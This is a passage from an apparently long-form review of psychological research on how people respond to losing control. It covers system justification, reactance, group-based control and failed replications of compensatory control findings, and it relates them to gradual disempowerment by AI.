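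A small Japanese study failed to replicate the main finding. Morinaga, Higashi and colleagues (2019), in *A sense of power and system justification*, surveyed 91 students and found almost no relation between how powerful they felt and how fair they thought society was (r = 0.08). When the researchers analysed questions about feeling powerful separately from those about feeling powerless, high scores on either tended to go with more system justification, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that powerlessness has a special effect.

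They then asked 53 students to recall either influencing somebody else or being influenced. The two groups scored nearly the same on system justification, with 3.42 for those who recalled having influence and 3.47 for those who recalled being influenced, on a six-point scale. This is weak evidence against the theory. An experiment this small would fail to detect a standardized difference of 0.5 more than half the time, and the students' answers to the system justification questions were not very consistent with one another. Taking advice also counted as being influenced, and students who recalled good advice may not have felt very powerless, although the influenced group as a whole reported more negative feelings.

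### Trusting the government and avoiding the news

People can also depend on a government because they don't understand a problem well enough to deal with it themselves. Shepherd and Kay studied this kind of dependence in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (2012). They predicted that it would make people less likely to learn about the problem and less likely to watch the government closely, even though they have so much at stake.

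In their first study, 48 Canadian students read about two experimental ways of generating energy by fusion, half in a plain description and half in one full of jargon. Those who read the jargon trusted the government bodies that would manage the technology more, averaging 6.3 on a nine-point scale compared with 5.4 for the others (d = 0.61). Normally a harder task is a reason to be less confident that somebody will succeed at it.

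The second study, with 46 students, used a biofuel instead and added a measure of dependence. Participants rated how well pictures represented the relationship between the public and the government. Those who had read the complicated description rated pictures of dependence higher than the others did (5.1 compared with 4.3), and this difference statistically explained part of their greater trust. Ratings for pictures of affection or equality showed no such difference.

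Trust in these studies could just be sensible deference to experts, because Shepherd and Kay described the government bodies as including scientists. However, the second study also asked whether politicians should have the final say on energy, with scientists only advising them. People who had read the complicated description objected less to this, averaging 4.2 compared with 3.4, with both averages on the unfavourable side of the scale.

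Shepherd and Kay next looked at whether people avoid learning about a problem they find complicated. They told some of 163 Americans that the country had 40 years of usable oil left, and the rest that it had 240. In the 40-year group, which had more reason to learn about the subject, people who found energy policy complicated were more likely to agree with statements such as "I would rather not know just how bad it is". In the 240-year group, finding it complicated made no reliable difference.

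Such statements may just reflect a dislike of bad news. In a fourth study, conducted in early 2011 as the country was recovering from a recession, 197 Americans read either a simple or a complicated description of the economy, then rated how much they wanted to read various articles based only on their titles. Among the people the recession had affected most, those who had read the complicated description were less interested in articles with gloomy or vague titles, but no less interested in those with cheerful ones. A separate group had judged the cheerful titles least likely to challenge the idea that the government could manage the economy. Shepherd and Kay infer that people were protecting their trust in the government. People may also have been protecting their mood, since the articles that threatened that trust were the depressing ones.

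The last study tested the whole sequence on 58 Canadians. People who read the complicated description of the economy ticked fewer things they could do to get through the recession, such as growing food or walking dogs (5.1 out of 18, compared with 7.2). They also felt more dependent on the government, trusted it more (4.9 compared with 3.7) and were keener to avoid economic news.

Shepherd and Kay suggest that these steps form a loop. Somebody who doesn't understand the economy feels unable to help herself, so she depends on the government and comes to trust it. To protect that trust she stops reading about the economy, so she never comes to understand it. But Shepherd and Kay did not follow anybody over time, so they have evidence only for the individual steps. Their statistical model fitted the data better in the order they proposed than in two others they tried, but a sample of 58 is too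 small to show which of several closely related feelings came first. They also point out that some people react against dependence, and mention the Tea Party and Occupy Wall Street protests in the United States.

In the fusion and biofuel studies, people faced a technology that they couldn't follow. Shepherd and Kay measured trust in the government that would manage the technology, but didn't ask whether people trusted the technology itself more. Few people understand how AI systems work, so the studies suggest that the same loop might make people trust the government that manages AI. They don't show whether it would make people trust AI.

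### The comfort of thinking the system fair

Jost holds that justifying the system is palliative, meaning it relieves distress without removing the cause. A claimant who decides that the rules behind her benefit cut were fair may sleep better, but is also less likely to ask for a review. The philosopher Jon Elster warned that an illusion's benefits do not explain why people have it, and Jost accepts the point. Partly for this reason, the theory now begins with the three needs and treats relief as a result of meeting them.

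*System justification theory* (Jost, Wakslak and Tyler, 2008) describes a test of whether justifying a system makes people feel better, using a simulation game that sets up an arbitrary hierarchy among the players. Players who justified the system more were happier and more satisfied, and felt less guilt and frustration. But players who were already happy may have been more willing to think well of the system.

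Wakslak, Jost and colleagues (2007), in *Moral Outrage Mediates the Dampening Effect of System Justification*, connected such feelings to support for change. In their first study, people who endorsed a system-justifying ideology felt less moral outrage and less guilt about their own advantages, and were less supportive of helping disadvantaged people. In the second, participants who read rags-to-riches stories, which imply that anybody can succeed, felt less outrage than the others and, partly as a result, were less willing to help. Jost mentions volunteering and giving money as examples of this help.

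The Association for Psychological Science's *NYU Study Shows Diminished Sense of Moral Outrage Key to Maintaining View* reports that the comparison group read about the suffering of innocent victims, so it is unclear whether the success stories calmed people down or the stories about victims made them angry. It also reports that moral outrage accounted for the link with support for redistribution, whereas negative feelings in general did not. People who are sad about inequality but not angry may do nothing about it, so a belief that takes away their anger could weaken support for change even if it left them just as sad.

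Later studies reviewed by Jost found a similar pattern in attitudes to protest. In a German experiment, young women who had read flattering justifications of sexism felt better, thought relations between the sexes were fairer, and were less willing to take collective action on behalf of women. In a nationally representative survey in New Zealand, feeling that one's group was worse off than others was less strongly linked to willingness to protest among people who justified the system more.

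Justifying the system seems to both hurt people at the bottom of it and help them cope. A study of gay men in Chile found that those who justified the system more also had more negative feelings about being gay, and that men with more of these feelings were more anxious and depressed. Among men with similar levels of these feelings, however, those who justified the system more were less anxious and depressed.

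## The view that people who lose control resist or act through groups

Jack Brehm, an American psychologist, argued in 1966 that people who lose a freedom want it back, an urge he called reactance. On his account, taking decisions away from people should make them harder to govern, at least for a while. Compensatory control theory and system justification theory, by contrast, both describe people coming to accept a loss of control.

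### What counts as a freedom

In reactance theory, a freedom is a specific thing that a person believes she can do, such as choosing her doctor. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, explain that she must know about the freedom and feel able to use it. A pensioner who has never heard of her right to a human assessor will not miss it if the government abolishes it. This limits what the theory can predict about gradual disempowerment. Many people have never believed that they had much say over the economy, and children who grow up with AI-run services may not think of a human decision as something they could ask for.

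An event can cause reactance by making a freedom harder to use (a threat) or by removing it altogether (elimination), even if the event isn't unpleasant. A favour, for instance, can cause reactance because the recipient feels pressed to return it. So an algorithm that gave most claimants more care than before could still provoke resistance if it took away a choice they valued.

Brehm expected reactance to be stronger when the threat is more severe, when it affects a larger share of a person's freedoms, and when nothing else can meet the same need. Rosenberg and colleagues find good evidence only for severity. One early experiment supported the prediction about share and another did not, and hardly anyone has studied the prediction about substitutes. People also react more strongly when they think someone is trying to persuade them. They can feel reactance on behalf of others, though their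 bodies respond more slowly than when their own freedom is threatened.

The most direct way to restore a freedom is to do the forbidden thing. After the drinking age in the United States rose from 18 to 21, college students who had become too young to drink drank more. People can also restore a freedom indirectly, by watching or encouraging others who still use it, or relieve the feeling by disparaging whoever took it away. The lost option also becomes more attractive. A home-care claimant cannot override the algorithm herself, but she can put some pressure on the system by signing a petition. She can also think worse of the minister and value human assessors more than she did when she had one, though neither response puts pressure on the system.

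### How well reactance theory stands

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, so early researchers inferred it from people's behavior. Since 2005, many have measured it as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) used this approach to study persuasive images that differed in features such as camera angle. In every condition, people who saw a greater threat to their freedom reported more reactance. Each additional standard deviation of perceived threat went with 0.38 to 0.49 standard deviations more reactance. People who felt more reactance also rated the message as less effective. The theory predicts these links, but people already annoyed by a message may be quicker to see it as a threat.

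Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a reason*, call the existing explanations for this reaction incomplete and "largely speculative". They propose that a forbidden act becomes attractive partly because it harms one goal, which makes it seem a more effective way to reach another. For example, a teenager may expect more fun from a drug because taking it breaks her parents' rules. Schumpe and Leander infer that offering people another way to reach the same goal should weaken reactance. If so, a government that offered claimants a human review could remove much of the opposition to its algorithm while still using it for nearly every decision.

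Much of the research concerns messages about alcohol, smoking or vaccination, and resenting a controlling message does not amount to opposing an institution. People also differ in how prone they are to reactance. In one experiment that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, a message calling COVID-19 vaccination mandatory provoked more reactance than one calling it voluntary, but only among people who were already prone to it.

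Rosenberg and Siegel also found in 2021 that a controlling message provoked the most reactance in people who had felt safe and certain beforehand. Among people who felt uncertain, it provoked no more reactance than a supportive message did. People who feel that their lives are out of control probably feel uncertain about many things, so reactance may be weakest in the people whom compensatory control theory describes. That would weaken the case that losing control causes rebellion.

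### When fighting fails

Reactance also depends on how hard people think it would be to restore the freedom. Schumpe and Leander summarize a later theory of Brehm's, which holds that people put the most effort into restoring a freedom when doing so is hard but possible, and little when it is very easy or impossible. This may help explain why people resist a restriction more before it takes effect than afterwards.

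In 1975, Camille Wortman and Brehm used the same idea to explain how resistance ends. People who expect control resist when they first lose it. If they keep failing, they stop expecting control and give up. People who never expected control have no reason to get angry and resist first.

Suppose a retired bus driver's home-care hours fall from ten a week to six. He expects officials to correct their mistakes, so he asks for a review and encloses a letter from his doctor. The agency refuses. The refusal makes him angrier and more determined, and he now values the four lost hours more than when he had them. He writes to his member of parliament and then to the ombudsman, and each time the agency refuses in the same words. After the third refusal, he decides that nothing he writes will make any difference. The next year the agency introduces a new kind of review, which he would probably win,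 but he doesn't open the letter announcing it.

His neighbour lost hours in the same week. She has never thought that officials listen to people like her, so she didn't appeal. They behaved quite differently in the first month, but a year later nobody could have told them apart by looking at the agency's records.

Both of them now go along with the cut, though they may still think it was a disgrace. An agency that counted appeals would see the number fall and might conclude that the public had come to accept the system. The bus driver could also have persuaded himself that six hours was fair, as system justification theory would predict, but nothing in Wortman and Brehm's model requires this, and the agency would have to ask him to find out.

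The model does not specify how many refusals it takes. Siegel and Rosenberg proposed in 2025 that two threats in quick succession can produce a "reactive spiral", in which anger left over from the first makes people more sensitive to the second. A second refusal might therefore make the bus driver angrier instead of discouraging him. The outcome probably depends on whether he still sees a way to win. A refusal that listed the missing evidence would give him something to try, whereas an algorithm that gave no reasons might discourage him sooner.

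### Regaining control through a group

The bus driver fought alone, but according to group-based control theory, which the psychologist Immo Fritsche set out in *Agency Through the We* (2022), he could also have regained a sense of control by thinking of himself as one of many claimants fighting the cuts together. People who feel little personal control identify more with groups that can act, and do more of what those groups expect of them.

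Stollberg, Fritsche and Bäcker (2015), in *Striving for group agency*, say that a group acts when its members freely form an intention and carry it out, as when colleagues annoyed by a messy meeting room decide to clean it up. Strangers at a bus stop are a group only in a loose sense. In the first experiment, 93 German students recalled a situation in which they had either no control or full control. They then named four groups they belonged to: a task group such as a work team, an intimate group such as a family, a broad category such as a nation, and a loose association. Students who recalled having no control identified more with their task group than those who recalled full control (2.75 versus 2.46 on a four-point scale, d of about 0.45). Identification with the other kinds of group did not differ reliably.

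In a second experiment, with 47 people, a reminder of low control made small groups relatively more attractive to those who thought small groups were better able to act. Perceptions of the groups' power made no difference. If people who lose control simply wanted a strong protector, those perceptions should have mattered, but an experiment this small could easily have missed their effect.

Reminders of death can make people keener on their own groups, which psychologists often explain as a wish to live on through something larger. The Association for Psychological Science's *‘Not Me, but We’* describes a 2008 study by Fritsche and colleagues in which this happened when the researchers presented death as uncontrollable, but not when people thought about a death they could control, for example by writing a living will. This suggests that the threat to control mattered more than death itself.

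Relying on an outside system differs from acting through a group because the system acts in a person's place. A woman who trusts the government to fix the care service doesn't have to do anything herself. If she thinks of herself as a member of a campaign, she feels she has a part in what it achieves and has a reason to turn up.

The motive to regain control through a group should also lead people to defend a government that their group admires. Fritsche accepts that when people support their government after losing control, it is hard to tell whether they are relying on something outside themselves or supporting a government they see as representing their own nation. Some of the evidence for compensatory control could therefore be explained by either theory.

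Groups can also lose freedoms. *Collective autonomy*, by Kachanoff, Gray and colleagues, reviews research on people who believe that other groups want to stop their own group from expressing its identity and running its affairs. This belief motivates them to fight for power and status. Disabled people might respond this way if they thought that officials wanted to decide how they should live.

It is less certain that joining a group restores lost personal control. Hoppe, Fritsche and Pauen (2025), in *The Control Motivation Function of Populist Attitudes*, asked people to argue against raising the retirement age to 75. Some were told to argue as the voice of a united people against a corrupt elite, and others to present their arguments as one opinion among many. In the first two experiments, with 126 and 211 people, those who made the populist argument felt more in control than the others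 (d of 0.44 and 0.31), but this difference appeared only after the researchers adjusted for how comfortable people were with their style of argument.

In the third experiment, 396 people first recalled an event that they had or had not controlled. Populist reasoning did not change the overall sense of control of those who recalled a lack of control, although they were expected to gain the most from it. Any benefit was among people who had recalled being in control.

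### Norms of change and norms of the status quo

Group-based control theory conflicts most clearly with the two preceding views when a group wants to change the existing order. Stollberg, Fritsche and Jonas (2024), in *To change, but not to preserve!*, argue that a group shows it can act more clearly by pursuing change than by preserving the existing order. Everybody can see what a union did when it wins a new contract, but it might keep the old one out of habit. They therefore predicted that people who had lost control would follow their group's norms more closely when those norms demanded change.

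In the first of two experiments, 177 students at German universities wrote down two aspects of their lives that made them feel either most helpless or most powerful. They then read three proposals about university life, on free research, the range of degree subjects, and student mobility. According to invented survey results, 82% of German students backed one proposal, compared with at most 20% of Polish and Czech students, while 40 to 50% of each nationality backed the other two. Some students read that the proposals would change current practice and others that they would preserve it, although the content was the same. All the students rated the proposals and how willing they were to support them, for instance by signing a petition or joining a demonstration.

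The prediction failed for the students as a whole. Stollberg and colleagues found the expected pattern only when they took into account how strongly students identified with German students. Among those who identified strongly, students who had thought about their helplessness were more willing to act for the majority's proposal than for the others if it meant change, but not if it meant preserving the status quo. They also viewed the majority's status quo proposal less favourably than those who had thought about feeling powerful.

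The second experiment, with 178 students, was a stronger test because the researchers registered their prediction beforehand. Each student saw both kinds of proposal: when the majority's proposal called for change, the other two supported the status quo, and vice versa. This time the predicted pattern appeared among students in general, at least for willingness to act. Students who had thought about their helplessness were more willing to act for a majority proposal that called for change (4.51 on a seven-point scale) than for the accompanying status quo proposals (3.89). Students who had thought about feeling powerful showed no such difference.

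These results fit poorly with compensatory control theory, which implies that people who feel helpless should want predictability, because change is unpredictable. They also fit poorly with system justification theory, whose supporters expect people with little personal control to defend existing arrangements more. Even when 82% of their peers wanted to keep things as they were, students who felt helpless were no more eager to do so.

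However, the second experiment is weaker evidence that people follow their group. On average, the helpless students were about as willing to act for change when the majority's proposal was for change (4.51) as when it was to preserve the status quo (4.40), and their willingness to act for the status quo was 3.89 in both cases. They seem to have wanted change whatever other German students thought. Stollberg and colleagues suggest that the students may have treated support from about half of their peers as a kind of norm.

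The effect of losing control is also uncertain. Students who had thought about helplessness were more willing to support the majority's proposal for change than those who had thought about power (4.51 compared with 3.94), but this difference could be due to chance. Neither experiment included people who had thought about something neutral.

### Elections after the financial crisis

Rodríguez-López, de Lemus and colleagues (2022), in *Political change as group-based control*, looked for a similar effect in how people respond to their own country's political system. They ran five experiments in Spain and France, where many voters blamed the established parties for the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis.

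In the first, 146 Spaniards read a text saying that people could control the effects of the crisis, one saying that they could not, or one about sport. Those who read that the crisis was uncontrollable justified the political system less than those who read that it was controllable (2.93 compared with 3.31 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.52). This is the opposite of what both preceding views imply. Those who read that the crisis was uncontrollable also gave less support to the conservative party that governed Spain (10 compared with 23 out of 100). On both measures, the people who read about sport fell in between and did not differ reliably from either group. The reading had no effect on how much control people felt over their own lives, so it may simply have given them a reason to blame the government.

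Two later experiments dealt with this problem by asking people about their own lives instead of the crisis. Recalling a lack of control lowered support for the main conservative party from 28 to 18 in France, and from 30 to 23 in Spain. But the French result was statistically reliable only when the researchers adjusted for political orientation. The old parties of the left did not reliably lose support in any of the experiments, so if people were rejecting the established system, they were doing so selectively.

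The result was different in October 2016, after two elections had failed to produce a Spanish government. Some participants read about a time when the Spanish people had failed to stop the coronation of a French king. Among these readers, those who had recalled a lack of control supported the governing party more than those who had recalled having control (29 compared with 20). Rodríguez-López and colleagues conclude that people first try to regain control through a group, then support the existing order if change looks impossible. In 2017 they tested this directly by telling people that experts recommended either change or stability, but the advice did not reliably alter the effect of losing control.

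Some attempts to find group-based responses have failed. In *Norm vigilance in reaction to control threat*, Czepluch, Jugert and Fritsche (2026) reported five experiments that had gone unpublished for years. During the 2016 European football championship, 108 German students learned that German bookmakers were either more or less optimistic about the national team than foreign ones. Students who had thought about lacking control did not reliably follow the German bookmakers' view more than the other students did, and they identified less with Germans (2.8 compared with 3.8 on a seven-point scale). In another experiment, left-leaning people who had thought about lacking control were no more likely to adopt the left's supposed view on open data. Both tests were too small to rule out a modest effect, and Czepluch and colleagues note that left-wing German students are often uneasy about national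 identity. If so, people may need to like a group before they can regain control through it.

### Replies from the two preceding views

Supporters of compensatory control theory could answer that a norm of change also provides order. A student who learns that 82% of her peers want the same reform knows what to do and roughly what will happen. According to Friesen, people get a sense of order from personal or outside control, and a united group might provide it too. This reply explains why people would follow a norm, but not why they would follow only norms of change, since 82% agreement on keeping things as they are should be at least as reassuring.

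They could also point out that campaigning for a reform is one way to strengthen belief in one's own powers, which is among the four strategies in their theory. This fits the results better. The drawback is that the theory then allows people to respond to lost control by either defending or attacking the same institution.

A defender of system justification theory could instead answer that the students had little at stake. Nobody's livelihood depended on the range of degree subjects, and a reform that most students support hardly threatens the university. In the first experiment, students overall also preferred proposals that preserved current practice, as the theory would predict. But low stakes do not explain the result for the Spanish voters, who depended on their political system and justified it less after reading that the crisis was out of control.

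Supporters of either view could accept that people first try to act through groups, yet still expect them to support the system eventually. This matters for gradual disempowerment because groups can lose their means of acting. A union whose members do work that machines can do just as well can no longer use a strike as a threat. Under the pattern that Rodríguez-López and colleagues propose, its members should then begin to support the existing order, whereas under Wortman and Brehm's model they will stop fighting it but may still despise it.

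## Whether losing control causes support for outside systems

Much of the evidence that losing control makes people turn to governments or gods comes from small experiments, in which participants often spent a few minutes writing about an event they could not influence. In the late 2010s, psychologists began repeating parts of this research with more people and stricter methods, and mostly failed to find the same effects.

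### The average effect across 55 studies

The broadest estimate comes from the meta-analysis in *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world*, which averages the results of 55 studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Landau, Kay and Whitson found what they call a moderate correlation, 0.25, between reduced control and the outcomes measured. Hoogeveen and colleagues give the figure as 0.24.

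The outcomes were tendencies to seek structure, such as finding patterns or preferring simple explanations, not support for governments. If one source of order can replace another, people who satisfy their need for order by finding patterns should have less reason to rely on the government. A large effect on pattern-finding could then even occur alongside a small effect on political support.

Even for seeking structure, the estimate is probably too high. Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, redid the meta-analysis and found strong evidence of publication bias, which arises when successful experiments are published and failed ones are not. Results vary more in small experiments, so when only the successes are published, small studies tend to show bigger effects than large ones.

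Landau, Kay and Whitson checked for publication bias and found no sign of it. Hoogeveen and colleagues attribute this to an overestimate of how imprecise the individual studies were, possibly caused by a coding error. Correcting the overestimate gave an average correlation of 0.26, and adjusting for missing studies that failed to find the effect lowered it to 0.186. That is still clearly above zero, but any such adjustment involves guessing at unpublished results.

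### How many people it takes to detect the effect

A correlation of 0.186 is small. Its square is 0.035, so losing control would account for about 3.5% of the variation in how much structure people seek. The equivalent standardized difference is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.372 / 0.983 ≈ 0.38.

With a d of 0.38, a randomly chosen person who has lost control would, about 61 times in 100, show a stronger preference for structure than a randomly chosen person who has not. If there were no effect, this would happen 50 times in 100.

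A researcher who wants to detect an effect this small can work out the size of the experiment from a standard formula for two equal groups:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

Here n is the number of people in each group. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the experiment's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, at 80%. For a d of 0.38, n is about 110.

Kay and colleagues tested belief in a controlling God with about nine people per group. Hoogeveen and colleagues calculate that this gave them a 12% chance of detecting an effect of 0.38 standard deviations, or 17% if the effect was as large as the original meta-analysis estimated. A simple comparison of two groups of nine reaches statistical significance only if their averages differ by about one standard deviation. If the true effect is 0.38, a significant result would therefore overestimate it more than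 twofold. The original finding could still be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it.

Later experiments on belief in God added little evidence for the effect. Hoogeveen and colleagues found that most of them had fewer than 50 participants in total. Only one, presented on a conference poster, gave compelling evidence. Its graph seems to show an average belief of about 7.8 on a scale that stops at 7, and its authors did not answer a request for their numbers.

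### The registered replication

Hoogeveen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 438 people in the Netherlands and 391 in the United States. Their study was a registered report, so the researchers and the journal's reviewers agreed on the predictions and the analysis before data collection began. This stops researchers from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that gives the result they want. Kay took part in the project, which makes it hard to argue that the team misunderstood the original method.

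Participants recalled a pleasant recent event over which they had either total control or none. They then answered two questions about whether God "or some type of nonhuman entity" controls events. The researchers expected a stronger effect in the United States than in the Netherlands, because more Americans believe in God and the Dutch have a better welfare state.

They reported the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. A value of 1 means the data favour neither hypothesis, values between 3 and 10 count as moderate evidence, and values above 10 count as strong evidence. A Bayes factor can help readers distinguish an absent effect from a study too small to detect one, which a non-significant result from an ordinary significance test cannot do.

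| | Netherlands | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a controlling God after recalling no control (1 to 7) | 2.55 | 3.37 |
| Belief in a controlling God after recalling total control (1 to 7) | 2.76 | 3.20 |
| Bayes factor against an effect on belief | 5.4 | 11.2 |
| Bayes factor against an effect on general feelings of control | 8.8 | 4.1 |
| Correlation between general feelings of control and belief (Kendall's tau) | −0.01 | −0.14 |
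| Bayes factor for that correlation | 12.2 against | 1,185 in favour |

When Hoogeveen and colleagues combined the data from the two countries, the results were 12 times more probable if the task had no effect on belief than if it had one. A reader who first thought an effect was four times as likely as no effect should now think no effect is three times as likely. This is evidence against an effect of the size that earlier research suggested, but even a study this big could have missed a much smaller one.

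Religious participants, who might have been more responsive, did not clearly react more than others in either country. Leaving out the 70 people who could not think of a suitable event did not change the conclusion.

The manipulation check, which tests whether a task did what the researchers intended, complicates the result. Participants had followed the instructions, since those in the no-control group rated their control over the event they described at between 2 and 3 out of 7, and the others rated theirs at nearly 6. But the two groups felt about equally in control of their lives in general. One American in the no-control group described a neighbour who had quietly paid the participant's bill at a restaurant. The participant had no control over this, but it does not suggest that the universe is random.

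So the experiment shows that this writing task does not strengthen belief in God, but not what happens to people who really come to feel less in control. Kay and colleagues had argued in 2008 that a check on people's sense of control might miss the loss if it came after the questions about God, because people who had just affirmed God's control would already feel better. That cannot explain the new result, since belief in God did not rise. Another possible explanation is that a reminder of low control prompts people to exaggerate how much control they have, which Hoppe and colleagues suggest to explain a surprise in their own data. If so, people restored their sense of control without help from God or anybody else.

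### Conspiracy theories

A conspiracy theory also offers order, because it attributes events that look random to somebody's plan. *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) reported six experiments in which people who lacked control were more likely to see images in visual noise, false connections in stock market information, and conspiracies. Van Elk and Lodder ran seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and the tendency to detect other beings. They found no effect of a control threat on any of these, and their Bayesian analyses favoured the hypothesis that there was none.

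Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, ran six more experiments with online workers. In the first, 272 people each wrote about a time they had no control, a time they had complete control, or their dinner the night before. This time, recalling a lack of control did lower people's sense of control. Those who did so averaged 2.64 on a four-point scale of control over their lives, compared with 2.96 for those who described their dinner, a standardized difference of about 0.6. Yet they believed in conspiracies slightly less than the dinner group did (3.66 compared with 3.99 on a seven-point scale), a gap that could be due to chance.

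This result partly answers a question that the registered replication left open, because these people did feel less in control and still did not look for order in conspiracies. Stojanov and colleagues then tested several possible reasons for the lack of an effect. Answering questions about control might restore it, so they dropped those questions. Their measure of conspiracy thinking was rather abstract, so they asked about specific theories. They also compared theories in which somebody controls events, such as Russia starting the hippie movement to weaken America, with theories that involve less control, such as a secret alien base in Antarctica. None of these changes produced an effect.

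In the last experiment, about half of 501 people read that officials had handled Hurricane Irma competently in 2017, and the rest read about the mismanaged response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. If one source of order can replace another, people who have lost control and can't rely on their government should be the most drawn to conspiracy theories.

People who had recalled a loss of control averaged 4.16 on conspiracy thinking after reading about Katrina and 3.98 after reading about Irma. People who had recalled something neutral averaged 4.08 after reading about Katrina and 4.15 after reading about Irma. The difference between these patterns is in the direction the theory predicts but is small enough to be due to chance. Stojanov and colleagues did not ask whether the articles had changed anybody's opinion of the government, so reading a few paragraphs about an old hurricane may not have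 been enough to reduce people's trust in it.

Stojanov and colleagues found an average standardized difference of −0.03 across their experiments, with a plausible range from −0.20 to 0.13. They left out one experiment in which the task had not lowered people's sense of control compared with the neutral group. The range excludes the 0.38 implied by the corrected meta-analysis of structure-seeking. *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?* (Stojanov and Halberstadt, 2020) combined published and unpublished studies and found a similar average of −0.05. However, *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* mentions a small effect in experiments that measure belief in specific conspiracy theories, but not in those that use general measures.

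How much this matters for governments depends on whether the outside power has to be friendly. Stojanov and colleagues point out that conspirators are nearly always malevolent and that believing in them carries a stigma, so people who want order can find it in better places. A supporter of compensatory control theory could agree and say that the experiments tested a substitute hardly anybody would choose. This would protect the claim about governments, but the supporter would have to give up the argument of Gibbs and colleagues that people also find order in powers that wish them harm.

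### Whether writing about a loss is too weak a test

The most obvious defence of the theory is that recalling an event for a few minutes is very different from actually losing control. Hoogeveen and colleagues suspect that remembering an episode at a computer is too mild to reproduce the original experience, and that churches may well fill up during wars and natural disasters even though writing tasks have no effect. Gradual disempowerment would also last much longer than a writing task, since people whose votes and labour no longer counted for much would be reminded of it every day.

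If the task is too weak to lower people's sense of control, however, a loss of control can't explain why faith in God rose in the early experiments that used it. Defenders would have to say that the task worked on students in 2008 but stopped working later, or that the early successes were partly luck. Hoogeveen and colleagues note that several other teams found that similar tasks made people feel less in control, and Stojanov and colleagues found the same in their first experiment, so the task seems to work sometimes.

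The effect of losing control may depend on whether people recall a pleasant or an unpleasant event. In the two experiments of *Lacking Control*, people who lacked control in bad circumstances saw more illusory patterns, while those who lacked it in good circumstances saw far fewer than people with full control. Kay and colleagues asked for pleasant memories to rule out the possibility that recalling something unpleasant had caused their result. Doing so may remove what makes a loss of control threatening, but then the original result with pleasant memories is more puzzling. This explanation also cannot account for the findings of Stojanov and colleagues, who let people choose unpleasant memories.

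Researchers can study people living through an upheaval instead of using writing tasks. In *Perceived lack of control and conspiracy theory beliefs*, Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt did this during political strife and after a natural disaster, and found "some limited support" for the idea that lacking control encourages conspiracy beliefs. Such studies are more realistic but harder to interpret. A flood takes away people's control, but it also frightens them and gives them new reasons to think well or badly of the authorities.

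### Whether the effect depends on culture

Gibbs and colleagues argue that losing personal control threatens people mainly in individualistic societies, where they expect to get what they want through their own actions. They describe a marketing study in which European Americans and Asian Americans were equally willing to play a promotional game. European Americans who won a discount were less likely to use it, partly because they felt the shop was trying to steer them. The Asian Americans were not particularly bothered.

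An experiment by Wang, Whitson and Menon, which Gibbs and colleagues also cite, comes closer to testing the theory. Lowering participants' sense of control led Americans to see a better match between their own personality and an invented horoscope, but led Singaporeans to see a worse one. In a further experiment, though, Singaporeans who had lost control put more faith in horoscopes for a close friend. Gibbs and colleagues infer that people in societies like Singapore look for order in their relationships, and may turn to family and friends as well as to officials or God. If they are right, a worldwide loss of control may not have the same political effect everywhere.

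The cultural account does little to explain the failed replications. Gibbs and colleagues class both the United States and Western Europe as individualistic, so the 829 Americans and Dutch people should have shown the effect if anyone does. In an earlier experiment by Alper and Sümer, which Hoogeveen and colleagues include in their review, losing control *lowered* belief in a controlling God among people who saw themselves as independent. Gibbs and colleagues predict the opposite, expecting compensation to be strongest in this group.

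Hoogeveen and colleagues offer a different cultural explanation. Few Dutch people are religious, so those who lose control may put their trust in the government or science instead of God. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* (Van Elk, 2022) reviews a larger set of replications that includes this study, and concludes that religion can give people a sense of control only in countries where being religious is normal. This would explain why feelings of control and belief in God were related in the United States but not in the Netherlands. However, the registered replication included no questions about government or science, so the idea that the Dutch rely on them is still a guess.

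### Correlations that survive

Although the experiments fail to show an effect, surveys keep finding that people who generally feel less in control believe more in outside powers. In the registered replication, the American correlation was tau = −0.14, which means that of two Americans picked at random, the one who feels less in control will be the stronger believer in a controlling God about 57% of the time, ignoring ties. In the first two experiments of Stojanov and colleagues, people who felt less in control believed more in conspiracies, whichever event they had recalled (r = −0.24 and −0.22). Van Elk and Lodder found similar links in four of their seven experiments.

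The pattern also appears in *Reasons to believe*, a meta-analysis of 279 studies with about 137,000 participants. It reports a correlation of 0.16 between conspiracy beliefs and existential motives, which include the need to feel safe and in control.

Perhaps, then, only long-lasting losses of control change what people believe. Van Elk and Lodder's results and the American data are compatible with this, and it would fit the argument about AI, which concerns lasting losses. But surveys cannot show whether low control comes before the belief. Someone who believes that God decides everything has to conclude that she decides little herself, so the belief could lower her sense of control. Stojanov and colleagues cite an experiment in which reading about vaccine conspiracies made people feel more powerless, so conspiracy theories may reduce people's sense of control instead of restoring it. Anxiety,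 stress or low self-esteem could also cause both the low sense of control and the belief.

Counting these correlations as support for the theory raises another problem. The theory holds that believing in a controlling God restores a person's sense of control. If so, people who have compensated successfully should feel fairly in control when surveyed, and those who feel least in control should be the ones who have found no substitute. Stojanov and colleagues ask which direction of correlation the theory predicts. Its supporters could answer that believing in outside order soothes people without making them feel personally powerful, but then it is less clear that the belief restores a sense of control.

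### Support for governments

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the most relevant experiment in Kay and colleagues' 2008 paper, in which the researchers lowered people's sense of control and those people defended their political system more strongly. The public replication atlas kept by FORRT, an organization that promotes reproducible research, lists only the failed attempt to replicate the paper's experiment on belief in God.

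That failure makes the government result less credible, because both results come from the same paper and theory. But Hoogeveen and colleagues note that religious beliefs are very stable and hard to shift in an experiment. People change their minds about governments more easily, sometimes within weeks, so a threat to their sense of control could still affect their political views even if it left their faith unchanged.

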